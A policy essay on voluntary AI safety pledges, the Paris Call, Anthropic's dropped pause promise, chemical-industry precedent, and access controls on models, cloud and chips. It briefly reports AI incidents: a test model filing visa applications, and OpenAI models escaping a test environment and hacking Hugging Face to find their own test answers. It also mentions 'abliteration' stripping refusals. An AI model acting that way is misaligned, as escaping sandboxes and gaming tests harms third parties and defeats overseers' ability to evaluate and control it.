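The White House followed up in October, when a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter giving it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not put up with late incident reports, poor fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

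The six companies and the task force did not agree on dates for the accord until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
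| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it has complied |

These dates are an improvement because, in January, journalists will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board committee's meeting is only a goal, and each company writes its own minimum standards.

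News reports disagree about how binding the deadlines are. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the story, calling the accord itself "nonbinding". With no known penalty, the deadlines are binding only in Trump's moral sense, though a company that wants government contracts may take them seriously anyway.

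### The Paris Call of November 2026

The accord is an American arrangement. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, to agree on an international one. The result was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which shares only its name and host with the older Paris Call on cyberspace. Governments and companies signed the same text, so it resembles Bayer's idea of a shared forum more closely than the accord does.

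The signatories' promises vary widely in strength, often within the same paragraph. The table quotes the full text from the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Subject | Who | Key words | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of shutting down models | Developers | "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | Firm, for models within the developer's control |
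| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Firm, but with no deadline |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | The developer can decide |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" | Firm |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No promise to legislate |
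| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | No promise to act |
| Reports of serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value" | A general promise with weak details |

The promise about shutdown is probably the most valuable because it covers training and internal use, when a developer could lose control of a model long before any customer had access to it. Bayer's registry of APIs would miss that stage. However, developers agree to have an off switch but don't commit to using it in any particular situation, and the words "within their control" exclude copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

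Open-weight models come up again in the discussion of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers acknowledge the danger and want to address it without losing the benefits of open models. Several signatories publish open-weight models, which may explain why they went no further.

Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", then "as appropriate", and only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies can therefore carry on as before, whether or not they already give evaluators access.

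In the section on incidents, all parties first "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The later language is weaker. The parties recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and they plan to explore how wide its scope could be. None of this requires them to contact anyone when an incident occurs.

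Some of the strongest language depends on governments acting first. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little to the law in countries that already have strict standards, and it has no effect in countries without any. The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating models and a standard format for publishing results, except for sensitive findings. This could be useful, and the lack of penalties matters less because it is mostly a coordination problem.

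### Who signed in Paris, and what critics said

The lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries on 10 November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch government's list from the same day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc also lists the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of ten companies. The list remains open, so these numbers may already be too low.

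The Paris Call was signed by three important governments, Britain, France and Japan, that had stayed out of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models in September. The United States and China, the two most important governments, did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta were also not among the signatories at launch.

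The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the organisations behind the call for AI red lines, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no shared limit on risk, creates no body to monitor the signatories, and has no penalty for breaking a promise. By contrast, Macron had written on the day of the meeting that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety. He also announced that all participants had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and responsibility. The declaration's headings cover all three, but its details on alerts are much weaker than his summary.

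It would be unfair to blame the drafters for all of these weaknesses. Each added enforcement provision would probably have reduced the number of signatories, and the nine companies might not have signed a text that provided for inspections. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to inspections.

The promises now overlap in an untidy way.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
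|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mistral | no | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four. The gaps matter for access control as well as for safety testing, because Amazon and Microsoft run two of the largest cloud services and neither signed the accord. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed another pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The companies promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. When a company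 signs five overlapping texts, it is harder for outsiders to keep track of what it has promised.

### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

The most careful test of the 2023 White House commitments is a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored each of the 16 companies on what it had made public, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

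A score of zero doesn't prove that a company left its model weights unprotected, because Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the result fits quite well with the idea that companies are more likely to break a promise when they are less likely to be caught, since they did worst on the promise that outsiders find hardest to check. Even if some companies were secretly keeping that promise, this wouldn't reassure rivals who couldn't see it.

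A high score for disclosure doesn't guarantee safe conduct either. OpenAI ranked first in the table, but its agents had hacked into websites. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the company had ignored concerns its staff raised about the cybersecurity of its models months before an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball adds that executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. A class-action lawsuit against OpenAI followed.

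The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a framework by a set date. In 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. Three of those twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published theirs before they signed. The commitments could therefore have prompted at most nine of the frameworks, and some of those nine companies might have written one anyway.

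xAI shows how a company can meet such a deadline without doing much. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing. It said it would finish the policy within three months, then took until August. Google ran into a different kind of dispute. It released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report only some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

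The frameworks are weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not stated numerically how much risk they would tolerate, or said which capabilities would make them pause development, although the Seoul commitments were supposed to produce roughly these kinds of thresholds. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the others' best existing practices. At least one competitor already follows each of these practices, which makes cost a less convincing excuse.

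The evidence on the Hiroshima code is thinner. By September 2025, twenty organisations had answered the OECD's questionnaire, including OpenAI, Google, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and xAI had not. The OECD did not verify the organisations' descriptions of their own practices, so the answers show what companies are willing to say in public and make the companies easier to compare, but they can't show whether the companies follow the code.

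For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies from the United States and China on 35 indicators, using public information and a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the indicators, so the exact grades deserve some caution. The low marks for control plans are more persuasive, because companies concede that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

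### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most specific promise to stop came from one company, Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the model until they were. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

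Anthropic dropped that part in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that it could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

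This is almost exactly the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Anthropic had promised to hold back even if its competitors didn't, partly in the hope that others would copy it or that governments would require the same of everyone. Neither happened to the extent Anthropic needed.

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. It would still consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met, and a company in a close race can nearly always find a reason to think it isn't clearly ahead.

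People who had relied on the old promise can fairly object that Anthropic enjoyed the credit for it for more than two years, then withdrew it when keeping it was starting to look like a disadvantage. The company did make the change publicly and explain its reasons, which is better than quietly missing a threshold. Its argument may be correct, but it would then apply to every promise that commits a company to holding back a model whatever its competitors do. OpenAI had already added an exception to its framework in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

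The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds. Since companies choose their own thresholds and no outside body interprets the text, Anthropic can probably argue that it still complies.

A conditional promise would be easier to keep than an unconditional one, because no company would have to fall behind alone. For example, a developer could promise to pause for three months if four named competitors did the same and an outsider confirmed it. This would require a reliable way to confirm the pause, as well as legal review, since coordination among competitors might raise competition-law concerns.

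### What happened in the chemical industry

AI companies have been making these promises for only about three years, a short time to judge them by. The chemical industry has a longer record. In December 1984, gas from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's reputation collapsed, and in 1989 the main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. The programme had no outside inspections in its early years and no explicit penalties.

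Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic releases from several thousand factories between 1987 and 1996 to compare each factory's emissions with those of similar-sized factories in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

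King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join for the reputation and then do little. Other explanations are possible, since companies chose whether to join and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data missed. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using later data and a different method, estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

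The same two economists found a much more encouraging result for accidents, estimating in a companion study that Responsible Care cut their likelihood at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and attracts news coverage, whereas pollution mostly harms neighbours and rivers. If the same holds for AI, voluntary promises should work better against failures that embarrass a developer quickly, such as a model that hacks a government website, than against slow or hidden ones, such as poor protection of model weights. Although a catastrophe would be visible, a company weighing a small chance of one would still ignore most of the harm, because nearly all the victims would be other people.

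King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 American law required factories to report their toxic releases. Without that law, the main evidence would have been Responsible Care's own publicity. The trade association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems only after Responsible Care's first decade. The AI companies' accord includes auditors from the beginning, but a company that fails its audit still faces no penalty.

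## Controlling access to models and computing power

Responsible Care did not bind chemical companies that never joined it, and the AI pledges have the same limit. Access control uses technical or contractual means to decide who may use a model, cloud service or chip, and to withdraw that use. It can also reach people who have made no pledge. Anyone who wants to misuse a frontier model has to run it on somebody's computers, and those computers contain chips that somebody sold. The developer, the cloud company and the chip supplier can each refuse access, but they have very different information about how their products are used.

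| | Hosted model | Cloud | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | The company that rents out computers | The seller, and governments that require export licences |
| What they see | The customer, every request and every answer | The customer, the number of chips and the hours of use | The buyer and the stated destination |
| What they can withdraw | An account, or one ability of the model | Computing power, immediately | Future deliveries only |
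| What they miss | Copies of the model that run elsewhere | The purpose of the work, and developers with their own data centres | Resale, and whatever the buyer does with the chip |

### Structured access to hosted models

Shevlane (2022) coined the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without giving them a copy. AI researchers had mostly been debating which models and code to publish and which to keep secret, and Shevlane thought this left out a better option. Some biology laboratories already use it. They print DNA to order and screen each order for danger, so the customer gets the DNA but never controls the machine that prints it.

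Partial secrecy works badly for software. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code that turns its output into text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Shevlane concludes that no amount of published information allows only harmless uses. A developer also cannot take the information back or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

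Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures. For example, a developer that didn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who planned to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a version without them. These controls are much easier to maintain when the model stays on the developer's servers.

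A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw a single ability that turns out to be dangerous and keep the rest of the service running. But it can't tell what its customers intend. A request to find weaknesses in a power station's software looks much the same whether it comes from the station's security team or from an attacker, so developers have become more interested in who is making the request.

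### Identity checks, vetted users and restricted release

Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. In February 2026 it added a cybersecurity scheme that lets people who prove their identity do defensive work the model's safeguards might otherwise block. This kind of tiered access lets vetted users do more with a model than the public can.

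Companies also exclude whole regions. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. These rules are crude safety measures because they exclude customers by location or ownership, regardless of how much risk each customer poses.

The most capable models may never go on general sale. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix their own systems before attackers find the same flaws. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how Glasswing expanded to Europe in *Access is Not Safety*. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened the project to NATO and to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Department of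 Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. The department lifted the order on 1 July, after the reason it had given proved exaggerated.

Within a month, Anthropic and the Commerce Department each controlled access to the same model. Anthropic chose its customers, as any private business may, and anyone it refused could look for another supplier. The Commerce Department used public authority, which Anthropic had to obey regardless of what it had promised its customers. Neither kind of control needed a treaty, but a scheme that relies on developers to decide who gets access should assume that their governments will sometimes decide instead.

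### Cloud companies and their largest customers

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, but in 2023 a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying a banking rule to cloud companies. Banks must establish who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and report it. Cloud companies would do the same for customers whose computing passed a threshold. They would record a customer's directors, its real owners and the purpose of the work, and tell the government about warning signs, such as funding from an unclear source or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

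The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, which a cloud company can estimate from its own bills without access to the customer's code or data. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 100 days, each chip would then do about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, for a total of about 10²⁶, the level used in South Korean and Chinese rules.

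Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. This would have affected only a handful of customers. Egan and Heim also wanted the threshold reviewed regularly, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

Five months later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies, in which they could protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper concluded that a cloud company could probably tell whether a customer was training a model or merely running one, and how much computing power it had used. But the company could not check what data the customer had used, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without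 access to code and data that customers want to keep private. A cloud company could therefore cut off an unsafe developer but would need someone else to identify it.

Many of the most advanced developers own their data centres or have exclusive deals with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover computing power that a company supplies to itself, since a developer could otherwise avoid them by using its own data centres. This is sensible, but it would require companies such as Google to report on themselves. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted the scheme.

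Experience in banking suggests that record-keeping rules need penalties to work. Egan and Heim report that American regulators barely enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers then arranged their transactions to stay below the reporting threshold, a practice that is now a crime. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, though a scheme for the few customers who train frontier models should cost far less.

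President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took up part of the idea, directing that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Customer identification returned through trade policy in January 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed some chip sales to China on several conditions. One condition made Chinese buyers responsible for rigorously screening their remote users to keep out unauthorised ones.

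### Chips and the American rule of November 2026

Chip exports are harder to control precisely because nobody can recall a chip after delivery. The seller knows who bought it but may never learn who uses it. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

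Chinese companies could legally rent chips instead of smuggling them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department took the view in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent Chinese companies chips that exporters could not legally ship to them.

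A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by attaching conditions to the chips. Suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if the chips' owner later starts serving such customers, and that operators have to add together data centres that work as one. Those already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

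The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure in US export law that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the 40% rate used above, 760 chips would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer, and a company that stayed just below the limit could not train a frontier model in any useful time.

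Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement as long as monthly reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The new control on data centres does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

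The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Egan and Heim asked for much of this, but they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access. They thought a ban would push China to build its own chips, whereas rented computing could be monitored and switched off at any time. The new rule is not a blanket ban, because the government can grant licences, but its purpose is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips.

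The United States extended its control to data centres in Kuala Lumpur and São Paulo without needing anyone's ratification, but it did need the power to punish. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing, and foreign companies may be put on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. No registry or industry pledge has penalties like these. The strongest control over computing power consists almost entirely of state coercion, which is a problem for anyone hoping to manage AI risk without it.

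The rule is also not a safety rule, because it restricts Chinese developers and not American ones, regardless of whether they pass safety tests. The same document formally abolishes an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting the trained parameters of some AI models. The rule shows that a government can use chips as a chokepoint, a resource that many need and few control. The United States has not adopted a policy of using that chokepoint to reward careful developers and exclude reckless ones.

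### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

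According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposals cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs. Foreigners could therefore keep using hosted Chinese models while the technology stayed in China, a form of structured access in which the government sets the terms. Technology that is already public through open-source releases would be exempt. This exemption makes sense as trade policy, since nobody can restrict the export of something that anyone can download. It is the wrong approach to preventing misuse, because it exempts models that developers can no longer switch off, unlike hosted ones.

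### Where access control stops working

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can cut off a user's access by closing an account. Cloud companies can still refuse to run the model for a particular customer, which matters most for large models that need many chips. But capable models increasingly run on small devices, and *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) warns that this is eroding the chokepoints such oversight depends on.

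Developers and states with their own data centres don't need anyone's permission to use them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their own test. No customer was involved, so identity checks could not have helped. Bayer's registry and other access controls mainly protect against outsiders, and much less against loss of control inside a developer.

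Someone who steals a model's weights can use it as freely as someone who downloads an open-weight model, and probably has worse intentions. The developer might not know about the theft. Companies published less about how they protect model weights than about any of their other 2023 White House commitments, so outsiders have little basis for judging how likely a theft is.

Copying a model is slower than stealing it but doesn't require a break-in. A developer can give its own model some of another model's abilities by training it on that model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies already applied to all three. Identity checks and monitoring make copying harder, but customers of a hosted model still have to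 receive answers, and every answer reveals something about the model. Restricted release protects better against distillation because fewer people get answers.

### How many months a control on hosted models buys

All of these limits make the protection temporary. How long it lasts depends largely on the gap between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the gap at about three months for some abilities and more than six months for open models in general. The field has moved quickly since those estimates were published in November 2025. The gap could widen if security agencies press developers not to release their most dangerous models, as Abecassis and colleagues expect, or shrink if distillation gets easier.

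Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January that can find serious flaws in hospital software. The developer gives access only to vetted defenders, who know of 100 programs that need repair and can fix 20 of them a month. These numbers are invented.

| When an uncontrolled equivalent appears | Programs fixed by then | Programs still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month, through theft | 20 | 80 |
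| After 3 months, as an open-weight model | 60 | 40 |
| After 6 months, as an open-weight model | 100 | 0 |

The defenders finish a month early if the gap is six months, but a three-month gap leaves 40 programs open to anyone who downloads the new model. The protection lasts only until the first alternative appears, so one careful company can't gain much time by acting alone. If a competitor offered a similar hosted model in February without checking its customers, even a two-year gap would make no difference.

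The average gap between open-weight models and the leading models may differ from the gap in a particular dangerous capability. An open-weight model that is three months behind on general tests may be a year behind at attacking software, or it may already have caught up. Developers can lengthen the delay somewhat by limiting a new model to a small group of users for longer before selling it to the public, which gives competitors less to copy.

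A delay of three to six months is valuable when defenders can use it. Software companies can repair a flaw within days of learning about it. But defenders can't make a population immune to a new virus in three months, so for biological weapons the same delay mostly postpones the danger. This strengthens the case for indefinitely withholding the weights of models that could help someone make such weapons, but the case depends on every developer of similarly capable models doing the same.

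### The cost to countries without frontier developers

Access control gives power to whoever can grant or deny access. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Other countries therefore face what the blueprint calls a choice between dependency and weakness. They can build their economies and defences on foreign models, whose owners could raise the price, copy their data or cut them off. Or they can use less AI and fall behind.

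Europe lost access to Mythos for less than three weeks in June 2026. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that a private company grants this access, and a foreign government licenses it and can revoke it at its own discretion. A longer interruption during a cyberattack could have been much worse.

The location of the servers is another weakness. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf during hostilities in June 2026, on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

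Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in technology companies. He replied that outside bodies could make the decisions about access instead, or governments could regulate them. He is right in principle, but the Mythos episode suggests that in practice the government involved will be the developer's own, which does little to reassure people in other countries. An international registry of APIs, such as Bayer's, wouldn't remove this problem, because its approval couldn't override an American order to stop serving foreigners.

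### Building frontier models together

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, of Uppsala University and Accelerate Europe, want middle-sized economies to build frontier models jointly. The blueprint, whose contributors include several Oxford researchers, makes the same case at greater length. Hatz worked on both, so the two proposals are not fully independent. Members would pool chips, electricity, researchers and data, share the cost, and have guaranteed access to the resulting model. They would also have a say in how it was trained and tested, which Anthropic's customers do not have. Sweden, for instance, could supply low-carbon power and researchers while other members supplied more computing power.

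Countries have a financial reason to train models together. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same however many countries share it. The blueprint projects that a leading training run in 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion and use a computing cluster worth about $20.6 billion. Most countries could not afford this alone, but a group could. The cluster by itself would cost about as much as the EU has committed to its whole programme of AI data centres and supercomputers, so the partnership would need much more money to stay close to the leading developers.

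Some of the evidence for feasibility is weaker than it looks. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those who come from these countries but work elsewhere have well-paid jobs in California, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. Distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on one model, would let members combine their chips without moving them, but nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to remain through 2030.

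The partnership would not make its own chips either, as they acknowledge. It would still need American ones, and the November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the five for which exports require licences. Members would therefore remain dependent, but their position would be a real improvement, because losing access to new chips would hurt them over years, as their existing chips wear out and become obsolete, rather than overnight.

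A new frontier developer would add to catastrophic risk in two ways that its supporters mention only briefly. One more organisation could lose control of a dangerous model or have it stolen, and one more would have to agree before everyone could slow down. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership isn't automatically safer than a company. They think democratic governments might compete less frantically and reward honesty in their models, which is plausible. But governments that had spent $20 billion to catch up would be under pressure to show results.

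### Guaranteed access in return for safety obligations

Stauffacher, who founded the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, would deal with dependence by offering countries access in return for accepting obligations on extreme risks. They would get help adapting open models to their languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and publicly funded open models. One of his examples is Apertus, a Swiss model whose parameters, data and training methods are all public. He thinks that without such an offer, most countries will see safety rules as an attempt by the leaders to stop others from catching up.

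Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly promised not to acquire them in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher notes that many people in the global South think the second promise has been kept poorly, so he wants the access under his proposed agreement to be real, funded and early. The agreement would be binding, but its obligations would apply only to models that were trained with at least about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models.

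Open models are an odd reward in a scheme to control dangerous ones, because nobody can withdraw them from a country that breaks its word. They make sense as long as they stay well below the frontier. For example, a model that advises farmers in Wolof doesn't need the ability to find vulnerabilities in power stations. Countries that want frontier models, as Europe did with Mythos, would need guaranteed hosted access instead.

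Without a treaty, that guarantee would be hard to make credible. A developer could promise a foreign agency a year's notice before ending its service, but the order of June 2026 would have overridden such a contract. The US government could publish a political commitment not to interrupt allies' access, but the same administration or a later one could drop it. Buying from suppliers in several countries would spread the risk, though few countries have a frontier developer to buy from. Europe could ask to run its own copy of the model under strict security. Washington would find this arrangement the hardest to switch off, but Anthropic would give up much of the control that justified hosting the model.

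## Testing, inspection and incident reporting without treaty powers

A cloud company that wants to refuse service to reckless developers has to identify them first. Most countries have signed treaties that require them to let inspectors check their nuclear material. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to enter an AI company, so outsiders depend on the tests that governments manage to run on models, the records that companies agree to show, and whatever becomes public after an accident.

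### Government institutes and their joint tests

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models. In November 2024 the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name, and the British one had replaced it with "security".

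The International Network of AI Safety Institutes focused its joint tests on method from the start. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. None of these subjects is dangerous, but the network wanted to compare how the teams worked, because small choices can change a score. If one team cuts off every answer after 200 words, it will mark the model wrong on a problem that takes 250 words to solve, while a team that allows longer answers will mark it right. The teams therefore recorded their settings, including how much randomness they allowed in the answers, and met every week to compare notes.

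Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second test, which examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced the test at the Paris summit. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automated graders did not always agree with human ones. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants.

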